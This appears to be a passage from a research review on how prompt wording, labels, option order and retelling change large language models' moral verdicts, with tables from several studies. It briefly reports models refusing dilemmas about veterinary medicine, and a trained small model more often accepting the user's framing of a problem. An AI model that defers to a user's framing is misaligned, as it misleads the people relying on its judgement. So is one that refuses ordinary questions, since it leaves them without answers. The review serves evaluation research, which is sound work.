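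The remedy is counterbalancing, a standard precaution in experiments on people. The researcher presents each kind of option equally often in each position and under each label, so that a preference for a position or label cancels out in the average. Oh and Demberg rewrote the code to counterbalance the options and tested a wider set of models from 2023 and 2024: two versions of OLMo, Mistral-7B, Llama 2, Llama 3 (8B), Llama 3.1 (70B), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The OLMo models chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios, and on most features they no longer appeared to have a preference. Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had preferences on several features, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

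Counterbalancing corrects the average but does not make individual answers more stable, so Oh and Demberg gave four of the downloadable models the same balanced scenarios under sixteen prompts. The table shows the percentage of valid choices that differed from those made under the original prompt, for four of the variations, and the percentage that stayed the same under all sixteen prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 (7B) | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
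|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Labels swapped, text in the same order | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Text swapped, labels in the same order | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Added instruction never to start with "I" | 87 | 6 | 34 | 12 |
| Same choice under all sixteen prompts | 0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

Some of these changes may be random. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, and Oh and Demberg do not report a noise floor. But two runs of an identical prompt with two possible answers cannot differ more than half the time on average, so the rates of 65%, 78% and 87% must come largely from the prompts. Mistral-7B appears to have been following position, because its choices changed when the two texts traded places but hardly changed when only the labels did. (Oh and Demberg describe this as a preference for a label, but a model that always picked the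 same label would have changed its choice under both swaps.)

To check whether the models understood the task, Oh and Demberg also gave them scenarios with an obvious answer, in which one case killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% of the time with letters, averaged over the prompts. Llama 2 was correct 90% of the time with the "Case" labels and 51% with letters, which is no better than guessing. Its inconsistency on the dilemmas could therefore be a failure to follow the instructions, but that does not explain Llama 3.1's inconsistency.

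Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in such dilemmas, but their data on Llama 3.1 are more mixed. In one analysis, they used scenarios in which the options differed in a single feature and compared the answers to three prompts: the original, a variation, and the same variation with letters. A model choosing at random would give inconsistent answers 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 did so 70% of the time when the choice was between men and women, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, and 16% when it was between people and pets. Its preferences were fairly stable on the two features where most people have strong preferences. A model that gives equal weight to men's and women's lives has no moral reason to choose either group, so it is not a failure of moral reasoning if its choice depends on the order of the options.

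### Answering no to both questions

The wording of a yes-or-no question can also change which action a model appears to favour. Suppose someone on an important call learns that a roommate needs help, and a model answers no to both "Should I leave the call to help?" and "Should I stay on the call instead of helping?" A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model prefers inaction, while one who asked only the second would conclude the opposite.

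Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on dilemmas worded in two ways, so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other. Using both wordings separates a preference for inaction, known as omission bias, from a preference for answering "no". Most of the models had both preferences. Their omission bias was stronger than that of the human participants, who showed no preference for "no". The study found the models' preference for "no" in an experiment with 474 human participants and again in one with 491, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

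According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, answers to the two wordings of the Reddit cases differed on average by 4.6 percentage points for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points for four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). Even the most consistent model had a gap about twice as large as the human one.

The preference for "no" probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one family of models.

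### Word, position and verdict

An answer of "yes" to a moral question affirms what the question proposes, uses a particular word, and picks the option that usually comes first in the phrase "yes or no". If reversing the question changes a model's judgement, any of the three could be responsible. Huang separated them using twenty dilemmas, most taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered the dilemmas in 1.35 million trials between June and August 2026. Each model ran with one or more reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The main results cover eighteen dilemmas, because models often refused to answer two about veterinary medicine.

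In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or does some harm for a greater benefit, and the other follows the rule. The basic comparison uses two prompts that differ in a single word. Each contains the story, then a question about the first course of action, and ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no." The question is worded "Do you APPROVE" in one prompt and "Do you OPPOSE" in the other.

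Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the course with the greater benefit when it must say "yes" to do so, and p₋ the probability when it must say "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always favours the rule) to +1 (always favours the greater benefit), and b measures its bias towards answering "yes". Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you approve?" in 90% of runs and no to "Do you oppose?" in 30%. Then p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3, so z is 0.2 and b is 0.6. The model leans slightly towards the greater benefit and strongly towards saying yes. A consistent model with the same stance would favour the greater benefit in 60% of runs under either question, so z would be 0.2 and b would be 0.

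The next step is to reverse the printed order, so that half the prompts end with "no or yes". If d₁ is the value of b when "yes" comes first and d₂ is its value when "no" comes first, then

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

The word effect and the position effect add up to d₁, the bias that a researcher would find by reversing the question without varying the order of the options. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, the largest in the study. For a bias b, the average share of "yes" answers over the two opposite questions is (1 + b)/2, so the model answered "yes" about 4.5% of the time. With "no" printed first, the bias d₂ was about −0.49 and the share of "yes" answers rose to about 25%. The word effect was therefore −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so the model tended to answer "no" and, to a lesser extent, to choose whichever option came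 last.

Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" disappeared when Huang replaced the answer words with letters, for instance "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". Eight versions of the prompt covered every combination of approve or oppose, A or B for yes, and either meaning printed first. Averaging over them cancels any preference for a letter or a position and leaves the preference for affirming or denying, which Huang calls verdict attachment. The result counts against the explanation that Sonnet 4.5 preferred "no" because it had no opinion, since a model with no opinion should still deny that it approves and deny that it opposes when it answers in letters.

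The table compares three of the models, all without reasoning. Positive values are pulls towards "yes", towards the first option printed, or towards affirming.

| Model | Bias found by reversing the question | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

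The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less reliable because many of its replies were not a plain yes, no or letter. Fewer than half of the planned comparisons were complete, and its verdict figure is based on eleven dilemmas. Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern of results, with about 90% of its comparisons complete.

GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual check. Its judgements hardly changed when the question was reversed or when "yes" and "no" swapped places. But when it answered in letters, it strongly tended to affirm, whichever question it received. An undecided model with a verdict attachment of 0.42 would affirm 71% of the time, whether it was asked if it approves of an act or if it opposes the same act.

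A check with the words "yes" and "no" can miss a tendency to affirm, because "yes" always carries the affirmative verdict. A bias of 0.4 towards affirming and a bias of 0.4 against the word "yes" would cancel, and the measured bias would be zero. Changing the order of the words does not help, since "yes" is the affirmative answer in either position. Two biases may not be cancelling in Luna's case, because the format with letters might itself create the tendency to affirm. But the tendency did not depend on the letters A and B, since it appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang tested in this way, including numbers and plus and minus signs.

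The result depended on the verbs. Huang repeated the experiment with pairs of complete questions about opposite courses of action, like the two about the roommate, and Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The figure of 0.42 therefore describes how Luna answers questions about approving and opposing, and may not apply to yes-or-no questions in general.

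### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning reduced some of these biases. Sonnet 4.5's bias under the reversed question shrank from −0.91 to about −0.21, and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to about −0.43. Luna's stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22. A researcher who only reversed the question would have missed this drop.

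The name of a reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. At maximum effort it did reason, and its preference for the last option almost vanished, but its preference for a particular word remained.

That last comparison also had the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues had found in benchmarks. At maximum effort, the strict scoring rule could not parse 2,400 of Sonnet 4.6's 6,912 yes-or-no answers. In all but one of these, the model had put the answer in bold with a full stop. The unparsed answers were more common under some versions of the question than others, so discarding them could have created a false effect of wording. Huang analysed the data with and without them, and the direction of the results did not change.

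### How close the model is to a tie

Since wording mostly changes answers that are near-ties, a set of easy dilemmas would make almost any model look consistent. To separate the model from the dilemmas, Huang fitted a curve with two parameters:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, measured separately with ratings. The parameter m is how much the form of the question shifts that stance, and s is how gradually the answers change from one side to the other as the stance changes.

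Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model leans neither way (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.73 and p₋ is 0.27, a bias of 0.46. If it leans strongly towards one answer (θ = 0.8), p₊ is 0.99 and p₋ is 0.95, a bias of only 0.04. The wording has the same pull in both cases, but its effect is harder to detect when the model leans strongly.

A bias near zero can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where wording could most easily change its answer, yet the estimate of m was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash also seemed unbiased, but it was close to a tie on just three dilemmas. The fit suggests that it had sizeable pulls towards "no" and towards the first option, which partly cancelled and had few near-ties to affect. GPT-5.4 mini may still be affected by the wording, since the data are compatible with any m from −0.12 to 0.09.

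### Ratings and reversed scales

If a yes-or-no answer depends so much on its form, a model might have no moral stance for the answer to express. The best evidence against this is that other ways of asking give similar results. In one of them, Huang's models rated how acceptable each course of action was. There were 24 versions of the rating question, made by combining two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), two directions and the two courses. In half of the versions a high number meant acceptable, and in the other half it meant unacceptable. After converting every rating to run from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), Huang calculated

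θ = (average rating of the course with the greater benefit) − (average rating of the course that follows the rule)

If those averages are 0.7 and 0.4, θ is 0.3, on a scale from −1 to +1. Between equivalent versions of the question, θ typically differed by about 0.14, and by no more than 0.21 in any configuration. The biases in yes-or-no answers reached 0.91 on a scale of the same length.

Reversing a scale has had far larger effects on older models. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes a test in which GPT-3.5 filled in a questionnaire on moral values that also asked about its politics. On the politics question, it almost always chose the last option. It chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs when the options ran from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", and "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when the order was reversed.

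In the 2026 ratings, the direction of the scale accounted for about 20% of the variation between versions of the question. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for 45%, and particular combinations of wording and direction accounted for 25%. The length of the scale hardly mattered. Reversing the scale still shifts the ratings of current models, but only slightly, because the total variation between versions is small.

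Gemini 3 Flash's ratings on several dilemmas were the reverse of the other models'. On one about Rwanda, its θ was +0.99, while the average for the others was about −0.67. Misreading the scale could produce such a result, but the difference evidently came from Gemini's judgement of the case, because it gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and its written reasons supported the same side.

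The rest of the prompt can affect ratings. When Huang queried Gemini 3 Flash through a command-line program that added its own context, the values of θ differed by 0.34 on average from those obtained by querying the model directly. That is more than twice the typical difference between versions of the rating question.

### Decisions in the model's own words

Huang also let the models answer freely. One version of this prompt told the model to "State, in your own words, the single course of action you would take." Two judge models from different families then classified each reply by the course it chose, or as not clearly choosing either. Both judges found a decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, and in those 22,471 cases they always agreed on which course had been chosen. Their few disagreements were about whether a reply had made a clear choice.

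In the typical configuration, the free decisions had a correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas with both the ratings and z, the stance calculated from the paired yes-or-no questions. If the models' answers reflected only the surface form of each question, these three ways of asking would not put the dilemmas in nearly the same order. The yes-or-no format therefore adds a bias to a real stance, and a researcher can remove much of that bias by asking the question both ways and calculating z.

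The high rate of commitment is weaker evidence than the correlations. The prompt just quoted begins "You must decide", so the result does not show that a model would take sides if a user only described the situation. Even with a correlation of 0.87, the methods can disagree about individual dilemmas, especially those close to a tie.

These results also do not refute Oh and Demberg, who studied different dilemmas and mostly smaller, older models. Llama 2 may well have had no stable view about whom a car should spare. The newer evidence does rule out the general claim that sensitivity to labels and order shows a lack of any moral stance, because Sonnet 4.5 had both the largest yes-no bias in the study and a coherent set of ratings. Huang kept the text of each story fixed, so the agreement between methods does not show whether a model's stance would stay the same if the case were retold.

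### Copying a questionnaire written for people

Researchers who compare models with people have a reason not to counterbalance the order of options. If the human participants all saw the options in one order, changing it for the model introduces another difference between the two groups. For this reason, the main comparison in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the wording, options and rating scales that people had received in earlier studies. The paper acknowledges that models may prefer certain positions or labels, but examines these biases only in supplementary tests.

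Identical wording does not make the comparison fair, however, if it affects people and models differently. Reversing a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 points in the Reddit dilemmas and some models' answers by more than 30. Suppose a questionnaire asks only "Should I leave the call to help?", and 50% of people answer yes, while a model answers yes in 30% of its runs. The 20-point gap could reflect a difference in values or the model's bias towards the word "no", and only asking the opposite question as well can show which. Running the original questionnaire and then a counterbalanced version would keep the direct comparison and show how much of the gap comes from the form of the answer.

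In the same study, when a model replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. Those answers therefore came from a longer prompt, which included the refusal and the second request. Takemoto dropped refusals instead, as did Oh and Demberg. This avoids the extra text but leaves out the dilemmas on which the model was least willing to choose, and these may be where its answers would have differed most from people's.

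## Moral judgements and the telling of the case

Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed and varied the question. A researcher can instead keep the question fixed and retell the dilemma, but a changed verdict is then harder to interpret, because some retellings should change the verdict.

| Kind of change | Example | What a sound judgement does |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | An account of a quarrel gains the sentence "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" | Stays the same |
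| Morally relevant | The hostages in a kidnapping become the family of the person who must decide whether to kill the kidnapper | May change, depending on one's moral views |
| Meaning reversed in a few words | A campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" becomes one to release "rightfully convicted prisoners" | Changes |

A flip rate counts every change of verdict equally. A low rate is reassuring when the edit changes only a detail such as the weather, but it suggests that the model has misread the case when the edit reverses the meaning.

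### Everyday dilemmas, retold

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts dated from January to March 2025, which made it less likely that they were in the models' training data. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

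Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, then wrote eleven variants of every post:

- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Six persuasion cues added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "I don't think I did anything wrong here".
- Two "point-of-view" versions retold the whole post without Reddit's slang, one in the first person and one as a story about "the main person".

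Two reviewers checked 100 variants and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. Both passed 94 overall, although one noticed unintended changes in 19 variants and the other in 8.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts on the variants that differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Published noise floor |
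|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 9.8 |
| All models | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits changed verdicts no more than the noise floor of 4–13% would. This slightly understates the effect of the edits, because their noise floor is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. When three runs split two to one, only two of the three pairs disagree, so the flip rate between two identical runs is about two thirds of the published figure, or 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek. The edits probably did change a few per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while DeepSeek's flips could all be noise.

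A model flipped more often on posts where its judgement had varied between identical runs, as one would expect if most flips come from near-ties. It also flipped more often on posts where it had at first blamed no one or everyone. How often is unclear, because the article gives both 54% and 30% for the posts where no one was to blame. Across all the variants, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was blamed at all.

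One post came from a man whose girlfriend gets anxiety after drinking caffeine. She asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. He ended the post by asking whether he was the asshole for questioning her decision. Three of the four models blamed no one. A variant meant to help his case replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and those three models then blamed him. In its explanation, Claude called him "paternalistic".

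Self-justification backfired in the same way across the whole collection, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Reports that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points. Neither shift is clearly a mistake. Someone who replaces a doubt with a denial reveals something about his attitude, and another cue, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", is evidence about conduct. The persuasion cues therefore belong with the morally relevant changes, and their 10.8% should not count as a failure rate.

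### Whether a change of narrator is neutral

The prompts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva print in full, suggest that the 24.3% for point of view may be due to other changes in wording rather than to who tells the story. The original posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" version did not change the narrator, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts. It removed the slang and changed the question from "Am I the asshole?" to "Am I at fault?" The answer labels also changed, from Reddit's abbreviations, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole", to plain descriptions such as "At_Fault".

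The third-person version also had new labels and no slang, and it flipped 27.3%. Flip rates do not simply add up, but the small gap between 21.3% and 27.3% suggests that the narrator accounts for only a small part of the effect. Oh and Demberg found that labels alone can have large effects. The new wording also changes the question, because a driver who dents a parked car through a moment's carelessness is at fault without being an asshole.

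Even changing only the narrator might not be neutral. A first-person account shows how the narrator feels about what happened, and it gives one side of the story. The instructions for the third-person version called for neutral language, which removes both signals. A careful judge might discount the first-person account for being partisan and then reach a different verdict on the third-person one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may have altered how intentional an act seems or how close the people are.

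Newer models show little sign of favouring whoever tells the story. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) compared each model's replies to two versions of posts from the same forum, the poster's own account and a neutral third-person one. A pair scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the neutral version, 0 if it blamed the poster less, and ½ if the blame was the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra all averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56. This is good evidence against a systematic bias in the three newer models, but it shows little about how stable their verdicts are, because the score would still be 0.5 if 15% of verdicts became harsher and 15% became milder.

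Changing the grammatical person can also change the model's role. *ABHBench* (2026) addresses the model as an android that has to act, and the model's decisions about whether to shoot changed when the prompt described the android from outside. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o's average moral score was 2.72 when it judged dilemmas as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. A model told to imagine being on one side arguably follows the prompt by taking that side, but these results mean that a score from one role can't be substituted for a score from another.

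### Reasons first, or no set answers

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the elicitation protocol. Their standard prompt put the instructions and the post in the user message and asked for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation. They tested three variants, which asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions to the system message, or sent the post with no instructions. For the last variant, another model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from those under the standard prompt.

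| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All models | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

The article concludes that the protocol matters more than how the story is told. The design does not establish this, because the two sets of flip rates come from different samples. The rates in this table come from only 100 unaltered posts, so most of the figures for single models have a margin of error of seven to ten points. The posts were also not typical, because the researchers balanced the sample by taking 25 posts for each of four verdicts that GPT-4.1 had given. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The sample of 100 therefore has a much larger share of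 borderline cases than the collection that produced the 7.5% and the 24.3%. Its noise floor is probably higher too, but the article does not report one.

The article describes the instructions in the standard prompt and the system message as identical, but the printed texts differ. In the standard prompt, the definition of the verdict that no one is to blame ends "Nobody needs to be held accountable. Shit happens." The system message leaves this out and shortens the other definitions too. Readers can see the discrepancy only because the article prints both prompts. GPT-4.1's 39% may reflect the change in wording as well as the change in placement. The two changes together had little effect on Claude (11%), which fits the earlier point that the weight of a system message depends on a model's training.

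The 55% for prompts without instructions depends on how well anyone can sort free text into five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on about two thirds of them, with a kappa just under 0.6. The model that did the sorting agreed with one of them on 48% of the replies and with the other on 56%. It put 40% of the replies under "no verdict", while the two people put 15% and 19% there. Many of the apparent flips could therefore be differences in how the replies were sorted.

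The coding is more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blames the narrator, where the two people agreed on 89% of replies. In a wider sample of 1,200 texts that included the variants, removing the instructions moved 775 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator, and 100 in the other direction. Random coding errors would not produce such a lopsided shift. Without instructions, a post probably reads as a request for support, and the models mostly responded with sympathy and practical advice.

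Reasoning hardly improved the consistency of verdicts across protocols. Four reasoning models judged the same 1,200 texts under the three protocols that had set answers, and two of them have a close counterpart without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three protocols for 67.8% of the texts without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so for 58.6%, and R1, the reasoning model built from it, for 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models differ in more than reasoning. Huang found larger benefits from reasoning in some models from 2026, but on yes-no bias rather than these protocols.

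### Where wording made little difference

Paraphrasing the prompt has had small effects in some moral tasks. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had models play repeated games in which the profitable move was also the unethical one. In one game, the model played the head of a technology company that could gain customers by training on data that violated users' privacy. The researchers wrote three paraphrases of the prompt for each of two set-ups and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The share of ethical moves differed from the share under the original wording by 1.8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

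That test is narrow, covering only twelve comparisons from a study with 32 set-ups and nine models. DeepSeek-R1 chose the ethical move only 15% of the time across the morally framed games, so a paraphrase could not have lowered its score much. Still, the result is compatible with the Reddit study, where small edits to the text had much less effect than new labels, a new question or a new protocol.

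Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested an earlier step in moral judgement, noticing what matters in a case. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distractions: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar by a numerical measure of meaning. A model's verdict could still change, because it could list the same features but weigh them differently.

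### Changes that should matter

Models respond to morally relevant information. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used dilemmas, taken from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. They rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the victims close to the person deciding. They averaged the results over three forms of question and both orders of the options. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

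People's answers shifted by about as much as the models' did, but different circumstances had the largest effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, a close relationship shifted answers most (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and explicit benefits (8). On average, the order was reversed for the models. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did when the circumstances changed, so agreement on one version of a dilemma is weak evidence of agreement on another.

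The opposite failure occurs when changing a few words reverses the meaning of a case. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier studies and reworded each one to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. Four models and 374 people then rated the descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the reworded set.

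| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Over all 30 items, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The other models fell in between, with changes of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1, and 1.25 for Centaur, which is based on Llama 3.1. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's was 0.99 on the original items, which would ordinarily be considered an excellent match, but only 0.53 on the reworded items.

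Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text that looks similar rather than text with a similar meaning. The prisoners are a convincing example, but some other items are less convincing because the rewording made them absurd. One person "closed the elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in", and another rescued "a tree from an injured kitten". People's ratings of such items tended to move towards the middle of the scale and vary widely, so part of the 2.20 points may reflect confusion. The model's rating of the rat traps might also reflect a consistent objection to killing animals. GPT-4o-mini may have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the instructions included a warning that strange wording was not an error.

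All four models date from 2024 or earlier or derive from such a model, so the experiment does not show how current models would perform. It also exposes a weakness in tests that only use irrelevant changes. GPT-4o-mini would look stable in such a test if it were insensitive to small differences in wording, but the same insensitivity would keep it from responding to "rightfully".

### Consistency without better judgement

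A model that cleared the narrator in every case would have a flip rate of zero but would not be making moral judgements. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a milder version of this in Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. The researchers trained it to argue about dilemmas taken from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, judged them against each other in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it had chosen. The training was meant to improve the model's judgement by teaching it to argue well.

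Training made the model more consistent. On 680 ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options had changed its choice 14.3% of the time, and this fell to 6.6%. Other measures stayed flat or got worse:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
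| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The losses are small, and choosing the moral of a fable is only a rough proxy for moral judgement. The experiment covers a single small model, though the same pattern appeared in two further training runs with altered methods. But the conclusion doesn't depend on large losses, because the flip rate halved and nothing that might indicate better judgement improved with it. Adding four chosen few-shot examples to the untrained model's prompt produced an even sharper contrast. The flip rate fell to 2.1% and the model sided with the narrator less often, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

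Averaging over prompts can also make judgements look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which violation was worse in many pairs of moral violations, and checked whether the choices fitted a ranking. Choices fit a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. Each model judged six sets of violations, with each pair shown in both orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set.

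When the researchers averaged all of a model's choices, four of the five models had an orderly ranking, with cruelty-type violations of care at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Counterbalancing is still the right way to cancel a preference for a position, but the resulting average may not describe how the model decides any particular case. The test also gave the models no chance to reason before answering. Wasson and colleagues treat an orderly ranking as necessary for weighing moral values but not sufficient, since a process with no moral content could also produce one.

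### Framing effects in people

People's moral judgements also depend on the wording of the case. A policy that will save 200 of 600 patients is the same as one under which 400 will die, but people tend to judge the two descriptions differently. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 such experiments with 49,564 participants and found a moderate effect overall. Some philosophers take such effects as a reason to doubt moral intuitions in general. Anyone who concludes from framing effects that models have no moral views would have to explain why the same argument does not apply to people.

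The comparison is hard to quantify because experiments on people and on models usually measure different things. A model can judge both versions of a case without remembering the first, so researchers can count how many of its verdicts change. A person who sees both versions may notice the connection and answer consistently on purpose. Researchers therefore often show each person only one version and compare group averages, as both Schröder and colleagues and Sauter and Schirmer did. These averages can stay the same even when the wording would have changed many individuals' verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

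A flip rate for people would also need a human noise floor, which is how often someone answers the same dilemma differently a week or a month later. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, observes that many people regard stability as a signature feature of moral judgement, but that researchers had seldom tested it. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a 24% flip rate is high by human standards.

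## Trying many prompts and reporting one

Readers of a verbatim report learn which prompt produced a result, but not how the researcher chose it. GPT-4o answered yes to Himmelreich's wordings of the trolley problem at rates between 14% and 100%, depending on the wording. A researcher who had tried them all could have published only one, word for word, and reported either that the model rarely pulls the lever or that it always does. Anyone who reran the published prompt would get a similar figure and have no reason to suspect that the other wordings existed.

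In statistics, p-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) extends the idea to prompting and cites Morris's complaint that researchers don't report the number and history of their unsuccessful prompts.

### Piloting, tuning and selection

Few people write a usable prompt on the first attempt, so there is nothing wrong with trying several. Choosing between them can be a problem, depending on what the researcher looks at when making the choice. Suppose the study of two hundred acts is meant to test whether a model judges harm to strangers more leniently than harm to friends.

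- In piloting, the researcher runs a few acts, finds that the model replies with an essay, and adds "Answer yes or no". This would be a good reason for the change whatever the model thought about strangers.
- In tuning on separate data, the researcher compares wordings on fifty other acts about which nearly everyone agrees. The wording that most often produces the agreed answer then goes into the main study.
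- In selection on the outcome, the researcher runs every wording on the two hundred acts and keeps the one with the largest gap between strangers and friends.

The published gap is misleading only if researchers chose which prompt to report based on its result, but they can do this without noticing. A researcher may look harder for faults in the prompt after a disappointing result than after a welcome one. Each correction may be sensible, but the researcher stops making them only when the hoped-for result appears. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) makes a similar point about developers, who may report the prompt that worked best during development without intending to game the test.

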